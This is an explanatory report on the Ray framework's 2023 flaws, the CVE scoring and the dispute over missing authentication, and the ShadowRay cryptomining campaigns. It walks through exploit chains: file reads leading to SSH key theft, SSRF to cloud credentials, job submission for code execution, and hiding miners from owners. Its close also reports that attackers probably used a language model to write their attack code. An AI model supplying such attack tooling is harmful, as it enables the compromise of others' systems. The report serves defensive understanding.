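# The huntr reports on Ray and the dispute with Anyscale over missing authentication

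## Ray, huntr and the flaws published in November 2023

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs, mostly machine-learning work, over many computers. In November 2023 two security firms published five flaws in it. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four of them and said that the fifth, the lack of any login, was intentional. Anyone who can reach an unprotected Ray system over a network can run programs on it, and attackers later did so.

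Three of the five flaws were reported by Protect AI, a Seattle company that sold security for machine-learning systems and ran a bug bounty platform called huntr. All three were in Ray's web interface, and Ray's architecture determines what an attacker could gain from them.

### The cluster, the dashboard and the Jobs API

Training a large model takes more computing power than one machine can supply. A programmer using Ray marks certain functions in ordinary Python code, and Ray runs those functions on whichever machines have room. A Ray cluster is a group of machines that Ray runs as one. One machine, the head node, assigns work to the others.

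On a cloud service such as Amazon's, Ray can also start extra machines when there is more work and shut them down when they sit idle. To do this, the head node needs a private key for logging in to the other machines over SSH (the standard tool for controlling a computer remotely) and credentials for the cloud account. Bishop Fox (2023), a security-testing firm that examined Ray that autumn, pointed out that Ray's machines on Amazon by default have full permissions over the account's virtual machines and file storage. An attacker who takes over the head node may therefore also gain access to the account's other virtual machines and stored files.

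People monitor and control a cluster through the Ray dashboard, a web interface on the head node that listens on port 8265 by default. Programs can also send it requests. Its Jobs API accepts jobs over the network, each containing a shell command, a line of text like one an administrator would type at the machine's prompt. The cluster runs the command, and the sender can retrieve the output. By default, the dashboard did not check the sender's identity. Bishop Fox submitted a job that printed the machine's list of user accounts, and received the list.

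Ray was working as designed. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) described running other people's code remotely as the core of what Ray offers.

It is harder to say how many organisations ran Ray. Bishop Fox counted more than 4,900 forks of the source code (copies that developers make to change it) and about five million downloads of the ready-made Docker image. Automated systems download the same image repeatedly, so the download count shows that Ray was popular, but not how many clusters existed or how many of them strangers could reach.

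### How huntr handled a report

Huntr is a bug bounty platform, which pays researchers for flaws they find in other people's software. Adam Nygate's company 418Sec founded it in 2020 to cover all open-source software. Protect AI bought it in August 2023 and relaunched it for artificial intelligence and machine learning only. Protect AI's announcement said the network had more than ten thousand researchers and offered $50,000 in a first contest, on the model library Hugging Face Transformers. Huntr (2023) also told researchers that it might multiply a bounty by up to ten if the flaw let an attacker read or alter models or training data. Ray was an obvious target because it holds both while it trains a model.

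Under a later version of huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, a researcher filed a report through a form, and at first only the researcher, the maintainers and huntr's staff could see it. If the maintainers accepted the report, the researcher and the maintainer who fixed the flaw each received a bounty, and the flaw could receive a public number. If the maintainers did not answer, huntr's staff judged the report within 45 days. The report became public 90 days after filing unless the maintainers asked for more time. For the flaws it published in November 2023, Protect AI guaranteed only that the maintainers had known about them for at least 45 days.

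Huntr said that it would generally respect maintainers' wishes, since many are volunteers working alone or in small teams, but it kept the right to overrule them when a flaw put a large number of users at significant risk. It applied the same rule to Anyscale, which was neither a volunteer nor a small team, and closed reports about Ray's missing login because Anyscale called the behaviour intended.

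The security company Palo Alto Networks has owned huntr since July 2025. Huntr stopped accepting reports on open-source software on 30 June 2026 and warned that it could not guarantee access to old reports after the end of October 2026. Losing access would make this history harder to check, because the public entries for the three Ray flaws cite huntr's report pages as evidence.

### Fifteen flaws, three of them in Ray

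Protect AI (2023) published its November vulnerability report on 16 November, about three months after the relaunch. Its table lists 15 flaws, of which 8 are critical, 5 high and 2 medium. Six had no fix at publication, and for those the company advised users to restrict access to the software. Dark Reading's *Unpatched Critical Vulnerabilities Open AI Models to Takeover* listed nearly a dozen critical flaws, three high and two medium. The difference is probably due to a change in the Ray scores two weeks later.

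The other tools had similar problems. H2O-3, which trains models automatically from data that users upload, would load a Java model sent by a stranger and run any code hidden in it. MLflow, which stores and tracks models, let a stranger overwrite any file on its server, including the one that determines whose SSH keys can log in. SecurityWeek's *Over a Dozen Exploitable Vulnerabilities Found in AI/ML Tools* noted that H2O-3, MLflow and Ray all came without authentication by default. Ray's makers had made the same choice as others who wrote tools for trusted colleagues on a private network.

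**CVE-2023-6019**, the most direct of the Ray flaws, was a command injection flaw in the dashboard. The dashboard can profile a running program, which means measuring where it spends processor time. A profile request includes a parameter, cpu_profile in the public description, that sets the format of the result. Ray copied the parameter's text into a system command and passed the command to the shell without checking it. Because a shell treats certain characters as the end of one command and the beginning of the next, an attacker could put such a character into the web address, followed by their own command, and the head node would run it.

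Two further flaws let an attacker read files. CVE-2023-6020 was in the dashboard's /static/ path, from which web servers normally serve fixed files such as images and scripts. It let a stranger fetch any file on the server. CVE-2023-6021 was in the interface for reading logs, where the user names a log file and the dashboard returns its contents. Ray did not check that the file was a log, so the dashboard would return any file that its user account could open.

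### From one file to every machine

Bishop Fox showed with CVE-2023-6021 that, on a typical Amazon installation, reading files is only slightly less serious than running commands.

The log interface required the identifier of a machine in the cluster, which anyone could get from the dashboard. Bishop Fox first read the system's list of user accounts, which gives the location of each user's home directory. A configuration file left over from setting up the cluster, in the home directory of the account that runs Ray, contained the location of the SSH private key. Bishop Fox then retrieved the key through the same interface and used it to log in as a user with administrator rights.

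The demonstration ended with a login on one machine, but the same key should also open the other nodes, because Ray uses it to log in to all of them. An attacker would need a network path to their SSH ports, which the head node normally has. A flaw that only disclosed text could therefore give an attacker control of the whole cluster. Each step after the first consisted of reading a file whose location the previous file had revealed.

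### Who found them, and when

Protect AI's *ShadowRay*, a blog post published after the attacks on Ray became public, says that the researcher Sierra Haex and Protect AI employee Dan McInerney set aside an afternoon for Ray and found several serious flaws in less than an hour. By then the company had good reason to stress how easy the work had been, but Bishop Fox's dates also suggest that the flaws were easy to find. Its team first found its Ray flaws on 22 August 2023, and McInerney reported one of them, CVE-2023-6021, to huntr on 24 August, apparently without either group knowing of the other's work.

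Credit for the other two is less certain. A copy of the attack module for CVE-2023-6019, in Vulners' *Ray cpu_profile command injection*, credits the discovery to the account sierrabearchell, which appears to be Haex's. For CVE-2023-6020, Rapid7's *Metasploit Weekly Wrap-Up 08/30/2024* (2024) lists McInerney as one of the module's authors, but module authors are not always the people who found the flaw. (Metasploit is a toolkit of ready-made attacks for security testers, though criminals can use it too.) None of these sources gives the dates of the two reports. If Protect AI kept to its 45 days, Anyscale had both by 2 October.

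The dates of the repairs do not quite agree either. The entries for CVE-2023-6019 and CVE-2023-6021 list Ray 2.8.1, which Anyscale released on 1 December, as the fixed version. Anyscale wrote that two of its four fixes had gone into Ray 2.8 before the entries appeared, but did not say which two. Bishop Fox found CVE-2023-6021 still present in version 2.8.0, along with a separate flaw that let strangers relay web requests through the dashboard. The two early fixes were therefore probably those for CVE-2023-6019 and CVE-2023-6020. If so, users of Ray 2.8.0 were already safe from the command injection on the day Protect AI announced it.

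### Numbers and scores

The labels beginning with "CVE" come from the CVE Program, an international catalogue of software flaws. Each CVE record is a public, numbered entry for one reported flaw, so people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The program authorises several hundred organisations, called numbering authorities, to assign numbers and publish records. GCVE (2023), a separate database that republishes the records, lists huntr as a numbering authority under the American non-profit MITRE.

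According to the CVE Program's *Ray Command Injection in cpu_profile Parameter* (2023), huntr reserved the number CVE-2023-6019 on 8 November and published the record on the 16th, the day of Protect AI's report. Protect AI, which publicised the flaw, also owned huntr, which numbered it and gave it its first severity score. Such overlap is common among numbering authorities, many of which are software makers that number the flaws in their own products. But it makes a second opinion useful, and the US standards agency NIST supplied one through its National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

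Both used CVSS, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. The scorer picks a value for each of eight properties of the flaw, and a fixed formula calculates the rating from those values. The list of values is called the vector. The final vector for CVE-2023-6019, with the weights from version 3.1 of the standard, is as follows.

| Property | Value | Meaning here | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can work from a distance | 0.85 |
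| Attack complexity | Low | No special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | No account needed | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | Nobody has to click on anything | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged | The damage stays under the same security authority | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | High | The attacker can read everything | 0.56 |
| Integrity | High | The attacker can alter everything | 0.56 |
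| Availability | High | The attacker can shut the system down | 0.56 |

The first four weights give the exploitability, a measure of how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The last three give the impact. The formula multiplies what each kind of damage leaves intact, subtracts the product from 1, and scales the result:

6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87

The sum is 9.76. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 9.8, and scores of 9.0 or higher are rated critical. Intruder's *CVE-2023-6019* shows the same two components, rounded to 3.9 and 5.9.

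Huntr started from a different vector. The NVD's change history records four versions from two weeks in November. It gives the vectors, and the scores in the last column are calculated from them using the formula.

| Date | Scorer | Scope | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | huntr | Changed | High | 10.0 |
| 24 November | NIST | Unchanged | High | 9.8 |
| 29 November | huntr | Unchanged | None | 9.1 |
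| 30 November | huntr | Unchanged | High | 9.8 |

The scope explains the first difference. "Changed" means that the flaw lets an attacker do harm beyond the part of the system whose security rules have failed. In that case, the CVSS formula uses a slightly different impact term and multiplies the total by 1.08. The result for this flaw is about 10.7, which CVSS caps at 10. SecurityWeek reported the score as 10. NIST judged that the harm stayed within that part of the system, and huntr adopted the same view five days later.

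Huntr's version of 29 November rates the integrity impact as "None". This looks like a mistake, because an attacker who can run any command on a machine can also change files on it. Huntr changed the rating back to "High" sixteen hours later. In between, the score would have been 9.1, the same score that OSV's *CVE-2023-48023* (2023) gives another Ray flaw with two impacts rated "High" and one rated "None".

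The change mattered more for the two file-reading flaws. Huntr had first given both a changed scope and a low impact on integrity, which gives a score of 9.3 (critical). On 24 November, NIST scored them with an unchanged scope and no impact on integrity, which gives 7.5 (high). Huntr adopted NIST's values on 29 November, according to the NVD's histories for CVE-2023-6020 and CVE-2023-6021. The lower score is right for a flaw that only lets someone read files, but it leaves out what they can do with the contents. For CVE-2023-6021, that included logging in to the cluster with the cluster's own key.

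The revision also seems to explain the conflicting counts in the press. Protect AI's table has two entries at 7.5 and one at 9.8, the revised scores of the three Ray flaws, so the company most likely updated the table after publication. If the two file-reading flaws were put back at 9.3, the table would have ten critical flaws, three high and two medium, which fits what Dark Reading reported. The column for fixes may have changed as well, because it lists all three Ray flaws as fixed, although CVE-2023-6021 could still be exploited in Ray 2.8.0, the latest release on 16 November. Either Protect AI counted a fix that Anyscale had written but not yet released, or seven flaws had no fix that day.

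## The dispute over missing authentication, August to December 2023

According to Bishop Fox, Sierra Haex filed two huntr reports about Ray's missing login at about the time Bishop Fox was writing to Anyscale. Both described the same basic problem, that anyone who can reach the Jobs API can run commands on the cluster. Huntr closed them because Anyscale said that Ray works this way by design. The missing login, the simplest way into a Ray cluster, was therefore not among the three Ray flaws that huntr gave CVE numbers, and it did not appear on Protect AI's list in November.

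Alongside its report, Protect AI released a Metasploit module that ran commands by submitting a job, though the company did not list the missing login as a flaw. A later module, *Ray Agent Job RCE* (sierrabearchell, byt3bl33d3r and Yokoyama, 2024), also packaged this behaviour as an attack, while describing it as "intended functionality". The header of another copy of that module, *Ray Agent Job Remote Code Execution*, credits Haex's account with the discovery and cites both closed reports.

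### Bishop Fox's advisory

Bishop Fox independently found that Ray lacked authentication on 22 August 2023. It told Anyscale on 28 August, and Anyscale acknowledged the message the next day. Near the end of the 90 days that Bishop Fox allows before it publishes, Protect AI revealed that it already had reports of two other flaws on Bishop Fox's list. Bishop Fox still published all three flaws on 27 November because its account differed from Protect AI's.

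Ray's missing authentication received the identifier CVE-2023-48022 through Bishop Fox's disclosure, even though huntr had closed the reports about it. MITRE reserved the identifier on 13 November and published the record on 28 November (MITRE, *CVE-2023-48022*, 2023).

A password on the dashboard alone would have left at least two other ways into Ray open. Ray Client, which lets a programmer's own computer connect to a cluster, listens on port 10001 by default, and it also ran whatever Python code Bishop Fox sent. Bishop Fox believed that nobody had published this variant before. Haex had reported another on 30 August, in an interface on port 52365.

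Bishop Fox also objected that Ray gave administrators little control over access. Ray's documentation described an optional mode using mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. But even with this mode on, Ray did not appear to support different permissions for different users, such as read-only access to the dashboard.

### A dashboard that fetched any address

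CVE-2023-48023 is a server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send web requests. The dashboard's /log_proxy path fetched any web address it was given and returned the contents. An attacker could use it to disguise the source of hostile traffic or to reach services that only the head node could reach.

Amazon's metadata service is the most valuable of these. A virtual machine can request temporary credentials to the cloud account from this service at a fixed internal address. Outsiders cannot reach the address directly, but Bishop Fox had the dashboard fetch it and received working credentials for the role that Ray uses to start and stop machines. The credentials were valid for about six and a half hours.

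The testers then used those credentials to change the startup instructions of an existing virtual machine in the account. When the machine booted, it connected back to them and gave them a command line with full administrator rights. They did not need to submit a job to Ray.

Another researcher had found this flaw, too, before Bishop Fox did. Bishop Fox says that Harry Ha reported it to huntr on 21 July 2022, when 418Sec still owned the platform, and that the report stayed private until November 2023. Huntr's later 90-day rule would have made it public in October 2022. Bishop Fox gives no reason for the delay, and it is unclear when Anyscale first heard of the flaw.

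### Two swapped numbers

The first version of Bishop Fox's advisory swapped the CVE numbers for the missing authentication and the SSRF flaw. Bishop Fox corrected this on 4 December, but Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* (2023), published on 28 November, had already repeated the error.

The mix-up could mislead people about what they had fixed. Anyscale released Ray 2.8.1 on 1 December with a fix for the server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, CVE-2023-48023, but anyone who relied on Dark Reading's numbering would have concluded that Ray now had authentication. The swap may also have affected the official data. MITRE's description of CVE-2023-48022 correctly refers to job submission, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which adds its own assessments to CVE records, classed the flaw as SSRF, whereas Bishop Fox had classed it as missing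 authentication.

With the numbers in the right order, the five flaws look like this:

| CVE | Flaw | Reported by | CVSS score | Fixed in | Disputed tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6019 | Command injection through the profiling request | Sierra Haex | 9.8 | Ray 2.8, probably (record: 2.8.1) | No |
| CVE-2023-6020 | File reading through /static/ | Unclear | 7.5 | Ray 2.8, probably (earlier record text: 2.8.1) | No |
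| CVE-2023-6021 | File reading through the log interface | Dan McInerney; Bishop Fox | 7.5 | Ray 2.8.1 | No |
| CVE-2023-48022 | No login | Sierra Haex; Bishop Fox | 9.8 | Not fixed in 2023 | Yes |
| CVE-2023-48023 | SSRF through /log_proxy | Harry Ha; Bishop Fox | 9.1 | Ray 2.8.1 | Yes |

The release notes for Ray 2.8.1 support the guess about the first two. The copy in Safety, a database of flaws in Python packages, lists only two repairs, both in the dashboard. One fixes CVE-2023-6021 by stopping the log interface from reading files outside Ray's log directory. The other moves the dashboard's log page onto that same interface, so the page presumably no longer needed /log_proxy. This suggests that CVE-2023-6019 and CVE-2023-6020 were fixed in the earlier release.

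### Anyscale's reply

Anyscale answered on 30 November in a post covering all five flaws. The post first explains that Ray is meant to run code that people send it, for instance through the dashboard. Anyscale therefore designed Ray so that anyone who can send the dashboard a web request can use it to run any program.

Anyscale concluded from this that the other flaws gave an attacker nothing new. It agreed that running commands from a malformed web address was "clearly a bug", but the sender could have run the same command by submitting an ordinary job. Since nobody gained any privilege, Anyscale preferred the word "bug" to "vulnerability" for the four flaws it had fixed.

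The argument depends on where the security boundary is. Anyscale placed it around the whole Ray cluster, including the dashboard, and told users to keep untrusted machines from reaching anything inside. Ray's documentation was consistent with this position. Dark Reading quoted one passage stating that Ray is meant to run trusted code in "a safe network environment", and another warning that Ray does not distinguish between a tuning experiment and the installation of malware. On this view, the missing login was neither a vulnerability nor a bug, because the network around the cluster was supposed to keep outsiders out.

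Anyscale also wrote that it had considered adding a login but had held back because it feared users would trust it too much and neglect the network controls that actually protected them. In the same post, it conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and that a login could be useful as one layer of defence among several, and said it would add one in a future release. It gave no date, and the feature arrived two years later.

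### How well the argument holds

Anyscale was right about attackers who can send the dashboard any request. Bishop Fox's demonstrations support this, although that was not their purpose. The testers got the same list of user accounts by submitting a job as by exploiting the log-reading flaw, so an attacker who can submit jobs has little use for that flaw. Such an attacker also has little need for a separate flaw to get cloud credentials, because a submitted job runs inside the cluster and can try to get them directly from the metadata service.

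If the four bugs didn't let attackers do anything they couldn't already do, then a company with an exposed dashboard was about as easy to attack after upgrading to Ray 2.8.1, which fixed the bugs, as it had been before.

The argument is weaker where access to the dashboard is partial, because Anyscale assumed that anyone who can send one kind of web request can send every kind. An administrator might put a proxy (a server that passes requests on) in front of the dashboard so that colleagues can look at it but not submit jobs. Browsers normally fetch pages with GET requests and submit data with POST requests, and a job submission is a POST, so a simple rule for the proxy would be to let only GET requests through.

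That rule blocks the Jobs API but not the bugs. Bishop Fox read files and stole credentials with plain GET requests, and the command injection also carries its attack text in the web address. The bugs would have let this administrator's colleagues, who had permission only to look, read the cluster's SSH key or run commands. That is a gain in privilege, so "vulnerability" is the right word. Neither Bishop Fox nor Anyscale describes a company with this arrangement, so it is hard to know how much the bugs mattered in practice for such users. But Ray offered no read-only access of its own, and a filtering proxy is an obvious substitute.

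A more common problem is that people do not maintain the network boundary. Berenice Flores Garcia of Bishop Fox told Dark Reading that an attacker needed only basic Python and a connection to port 8265 or 10001, from the internet or a local network. Most administrators know to keep an internal tool off the internet. A local network is harder to secure because it may include hundreds of office computers, and one infected laptop is enough to put an attacker inside the boundary.

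Access to a Ray cluster on Amazon's cloud also gives access to resources outside the cluster, because Ray's machines there have broad rights by default. Under Anyscale's model, a company that lets a data scientist run experiments on Ray gives that person control of every virtual machine it rents, perhaps without meaning to, unless somebody narrows the cloud permissions. The boundary around the cluster defines whom Ray trusts, but someone who abuses that trust can do damage outside the cluster.

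Anyscale's worry about false confidence has some merit. Commands could enter through at least three ports, so a login that covered only one would have given the partial protection that Anyscale feared. But Ray already had an optional TLS mode, which users could overestimate just as easily. The worry also applies only to people who know that Ray has no login, because users who assume that it checks who is connecting already have false confidence.

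It is uncertain how clearly Anyscale had warned such people. The passages Dark Reading quoted were in the documentation by 28 November. A week later, Bishop Fox noted that Anyscale had updated the documentation to warn about exposing Ray's services without further controls, which suggests the earlier wording could have been clearer.

The two companies gave users nearly the same advice. Bishop Fox recommended putting clusters on isolated networks, with access through a bastion host, a single guarded machine that administrators log in to first. For anyone who needed the dashboard outside that network, it suggested a proxy that requires a login. Anyscale told users to block untrusted machines, which amounts to much the same. The companies disagreed about who is responsible when users do not do this. The CVE Program has no procedure for settling that question, only a tag that marks a record as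 disputed.

### What the disputed tag means

Both of MITRE's records on Ray carry the disputed tag, with a note saying that Anyscale considers the report "irrelevant" because Ray is not for use outside a strictly controlled network. The note is older than Anyscale's post, as MITRE's text for CVE-2023-48023 dates from 28 November, two days earlier. MITRE could have taken the position from Bishop Fox or from Ray's documentation. None of the published records shows who asked for the tag.

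The tag records only a disagreement. In its archived *Frequently Asked Questions*, the CVE Program explains that it does not determine which party is correct and encourages readers to look into the matter themselves. By contrast, the programme advises people to ignore rejected records.

The dispute policy in force in 2023 (CVE Program, 2022) describes a case very like Ray's, in which an outside researcher reports a flaw and the software maker replies that the product is behaving as intended. If nobody can prove either view, the maker may dispute the record. The maker sends its reasons to the authority that issued the record, which has three business days to acknowledge them and normally five more to decide. Either side can then appeal to higher levels of the programme. Some records also carry the "disputed" tag from the start, when people agree that a bug exists but not that it is a vulnerability.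 MITRE's two records may well belong to this group, given the date of the note.

That policy also explains how CVE-2023-48023 can be both fixed and disputed. It does not treat a patch as proof that a vulnerability existed, since developers also fix ordinary bugs. Safety lists the flaw as fixed in Ray 2.8.1 and reproduces Anyscale's objection directly below. MITRE's text does not mention the fix, so a reader who sees only that record could think Anyscale refused to fix the flaw.

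A high severity score does not settle the dispute. NVD's *CVE-2023-48023 Detail* displays the word "Disputed" above a critical score of 9.1, which NIST and CISA each calculated. Both agencies rated the severity on the assumption that the missing authentication is a flaw. The NVD states that it does not help decide whether a CVE is legitimate and that it has only public information about disputes. It also warns that CVSS does not measure risk. In Ray's case, the risk depends mostly on who can reach a particular cluster's dashboard, which the score cannot reflect.

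Whether a Ray flaw has the tag depends on which organisation wrote its record. Anyscale's argument covered all five flaws, but only MITRE's two have the tag. For its three, huntr instead added a link to Anyscale's reply, on 6 December in the case of NVD's *CVE-2023-6021*. The SSRF and log-reading flaws are very similar, in that both let a stranger extract secrets through the dashboard and Anyscale fixed both in the same release, but only one of them has the tag.

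Disputed records are rare, so the tag stands out. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Program's board, counted 126 disputed records among the 31,103 numbered for 2023, or about 0.4 per cent. Two of the 126 are for Ray. He found another 17 that the programme had first marked as disputed and later rejected. He advised finding out what people disagree about in each case, which is feasible with so few. Automated scanners do not check this, and some later skipped CVE-2023-48022 because of the tag.

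Newer rules would not clearly favour either side. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), numbering authorities should count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially settings that allow direct exploitation, as Ray's open Jobs API does. But an authority can make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known, and Anyscale could point to its documentation. The authority has to judge whether users knew. If it cannot decide, it is supposed to assign a number so that people can at least discuss the problem under one name. The rules do not apply to records published before they took effect, so MITRE's two entries stay as they are unless somebody reopens the dispute.

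## Attacks on exposed Ray clusters, 2023 to 2026

On 26 March 2024, four months after MITRE published CVE-2023-48022, the Israeli security company Oligo reported that attackers were exploiting the missing login to take over Ray clusters. *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* named the flaw ShadowRay, and people soon used the name for the attacks too. Oligo described them as the first known attacks on AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure.

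### What the job histories showed

Much of the evidence came from the victims' Ray dashboards, which list the jobs a cluster has run and their commands. Anyone who opens an exposed dashboard can read this list. The attackers got in by submitting jobs, so Oligo's researchers could read what they had done.

The oldest attack in those lists dates from 5 September 2023. A job on one cluster opened a reverse shell, in which the compromised machine connects out to the attacker's computer and gives the attacker a command line. MITRE published the CVE record twelve weeks later. Still, TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* reports that Oligo did not consider ShadowRay a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker knows about it. Anyscale had acknowledged Bishop Fox's message a week before the reverse shell.

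The first cryptocurrency miner that Oligo noticed dates from 21 February 2024. Public scan data showed that an address involved in that attack had accepted connections since 5 September, and Oligo suggested that the breach might be just as old. An open port shows only that a connection was possible, so the recorded reverse shell is better evidence that the attacks began early.

The attackers used Interactsh, a free service popular with security testers, to find clusters that would run their commands. They submitted a small job that made each cluster look up a unique internet address belonging to the service. They learned from the lookup that the job had run and where the machine was.

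The attackers then used the processors of many of the clusters to mine cryptocurrency. Miners usually work in pools that share the proceeds, and the attackers' commands contained their pool usernames. Oligo Security looked up one username and found it ranked 148th out of 3,216. The researchers suspected an established group because they found similar methods on many clusters, but they did not name one.

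Oligo also found passwords for live databases, SSH keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Stripe, Slack and Hugging Face on the clusters. An attacker could use a Hugging Face token to replace a company's published models with malicious ones that other people might download. Some clusters also had administrator rights over other systems in the same cloud account.

The evidence of actual theft is narrower. The job histories showed that attackers repeatedly copied password hashes, the scrambled form in which a machine stores its users' passwords. For most of the other credentials, Oligo showed only that attackers could access them. It also said attackers could tamper with models during training, but reported no case of it.

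### How many clusters

Two days after Oligo's report, the internet-scanning company Censys published its own count in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). The figures from that week measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | Compromised clusters | Oligo Security |
| Thousands | Compromised servers | Oligo Security |
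| About 500 | Exposed internet addresses | Oligo, speaking to TechTarget |
| 315 | Machines with an exposed Ray dashboard | Censys |
| Almost $1 billion | Estimated value of the machines and computing power that attackers might have taken over | Oligo Security |

Oligo's two figures for compromised systems are compatible, because one exposed dashboard can control many machines. A few hundred clusters with ten machines each would contain thousands of servers. But Oligo also wrote that thousands of companies were exposed, which is hard to reconcile with 500 addresses. It told TechTarget that the addresses "could equate to hundreds of organizations". By then the larger number was already in the headline of The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say*. In April, VentureBeat's *Anyscale addresses critical vulnerability on Ray framework but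 thousands were still exposed* repeated it, although the only current count in the article was Censys's 315.

Censys's figure counts dashboards that Censys could reach, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Censys could not tell which versions of Ray they ran. It also found a login page on 77 per cent of the machines. Ray had no login of its own, so these pages may have belonged to other programs on the same machines or to proxies that the owners had put in front of Ray.

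The billion-dollar estimate is weak evidence of how much victims lost, and nothing suggests that the attackers earned that much. Oligo noted that a single machine with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) could cost up to $858,480 a year to rent from Amazon. At that price, about 1,165 machines would cost a billion dollars a year. Oligo did not publish the number or mix of machines behind its estimate.

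In Anyscale's first statement, a spokesperson told TechTarget that, to the company's knowledge, no Anyscale customers had reported malicious activity that could be related to the flaw. TechTarget's summary line broadened this to no reports of exploitation at all. The clusters that Anyscale hosts for its customers require authentication, so the lack of reports from them is almost no evidence about attacks on people who run the free software themselves. A day later, Anyscale acknowledged in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* that Oligo had reported evidence of attacks on some open-source clusters.

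### The "shadow vulnerability" argument

Oligo Security uses the term "shadow vulnerability" for a flaw that attackers can exploit but ordinary scanners miss. Many companies look for flaws by checking their software packages against a database of known ones. Oligo found no entry for CVE-2023-48022 in OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, and said that many scanners ignored disputed records anyway. A security team could therefore run its usual checks and not learn that Ray's dashboard accepts commands without authentication. The industry experts Oligo spoke to had not heard of the Jobs API.

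According to the security company Socket, the gap in OSV came from an error in its import code, which confused disputed records with rejected ones. A one-line correction restored more than 500 entries. Socket found the same problem in GitHub's database and submitted a correction for the Ray entry. GitHub had published that entry in November 2023 but did not review it until 30 September 2025, according to OSV's copy, *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023).

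The tag did hide the flaw from some users, but it is less clear how much this helped the attackers. The reverse shell of September 2023 came before there was a record to tag. Protect AI complained that many professional scanners lacked checks for flaws in AI tools, so the dispute was not the only reason scanners failed to report this one. The tag also did not stop a scanner company from writing a check once it saw a reason to. Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), a test for the open Jobs API, came out on 19 April, just over three weeks after Oligo's report.

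A package scanner's warning would have had limited use because every version of Ray at the time had the same open Jobs API. The scanner would have flagged clusters on closed networks as well as those on the internet, and there was no safe version to install. Still, a warning might have led somebody to check the firewall.

Oligo's other explanation was the way people install Ray. Many start from a template, and many templates set the dashboard to listen on all of a machine's network connections instead of accepting only programs on the same machine. Without a firewall, the dashboard may then be open to the internet. Oligo said that Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, encouraged the same setting. This is awkward for Anyscale, whose case depended on its documentation, because users who copied the example without reading the security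 page got the open dashboard and missed the warning. Neil Carpenter of Orca Security similarly complained to VentureBeat that the only protection for some critical components was a note on the last page of the documentation.

Oligo had a commercial interest in the argument. It sells runtime protection, software that watches programs while they run, and in its report it recommends runtime monitoring for flaws that scanners miss. But it also thanks Anyscale's security team in the report for responding quickly and cooperating fully.

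### Anyscale's port checker

Anyscale answered on 27 March. It still described the affected clusters as misconfigured, but it released a tool to help users check whether theirs was one of them. A user runs a script on a machine in the cluster, and the script lists the ports Ray is using. An Anyscale server then tries to connect to those ports from outside, and the script reports whether the server succeeded.

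Anyscale disclosed the tool's limits. The script can miss an open dashboard if a firewall forwards traffic from a different outside port. It can also raise a false alarm, because it does not check whether Ray is the program behind the open port or whether that program requires a password. Testing from Anyscale's server also does not show who can reach the cluster from inside a company's network, though users could run the server themselves and test from other locations.

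This tool only tested for open ports, and Anyscale planned to include the same test in Ray 2.11. TechTarget mistakenly called it "a new authentication tool" and expected authentication in Ray 2.11 that April. Readers who upgraded because of the article would have had a better way to discover an exposed dashboard, but the dashboard would still not have required a login.

Oligo Security reported that Anyscale also delayed adding authorisation because it considered the work complicated and likely to break existing programs. According to Oligo, Anyscale recognised the gap as technical debt, meaning work that developers have put off. In 2023 Anyscale had stressed the danger of false confidence. The two reasons are compatible, but Anyscale conceded more with the later one, because it treated authorisation as something Ray ought to have.

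Protect AI called the campaign "inevitable" and expected more like it against other AI tools. It said it had published its testing tools because it was still convinced that Ray was dangerous. The attackers behind the next large campaign got into clusters using ShadowRay demonstration code they had found on the internet, although Oligo did not say whose code it was.

### ShadowRay 2.0

Oligo found that campaign in early November 2025, after noticing that some of its customers used Ray and deciding to look at the framework again. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) attributed the campaign to new attackers, mainly one using the name IronErn440. None of the victims were Oligo customers. The campaign might have begun as early as September 2024.

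The attackers again got in by submitting jobs to open dashboards, but once inside they made more use of Ray itself. Ray lets a programmer assign a job to a particular machine. The attackers' program used Ray to list every working machine in the cluster, then sent each one a job that installed their software. They did not have to break into the other machines, because Ray is designed to run code on all of them. When a job failed, the dashboard displayed the error message, and the attackers used it to correct their code and try again.

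The attackers tried to hide their mining. Their program measured the cluster's processors and took about 60 per cent of them, which left enough for the owner's work to continue. It gave the miners the names of ordinary system processes, and Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while the miners were using them. Several groups were competing for the same clusters, so the attackers also shut down rivals' miners and blocked the mining pools they used.

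Infected clusters searched the internet for other open Ray dashboards and attacked them. This made the operation a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under common control. The attackers also used it to flood other servers with traffic, possibly those of competing mining pools. On one server, Oligo found 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and training data that the attackers could access. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

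Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded that a language model had probably written much of the attack code. The code contained explanatory comments and pointless status messages like those such models often produce, and one comment read like an answer to a specific request. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on style, which a human could imitate or a copied script could carry over. Morag (2026), in *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape*, thought AI had probably helped another group attacking Ray to adapt its code. The attackers did not need a new technique to get in, whether or not they used AI.

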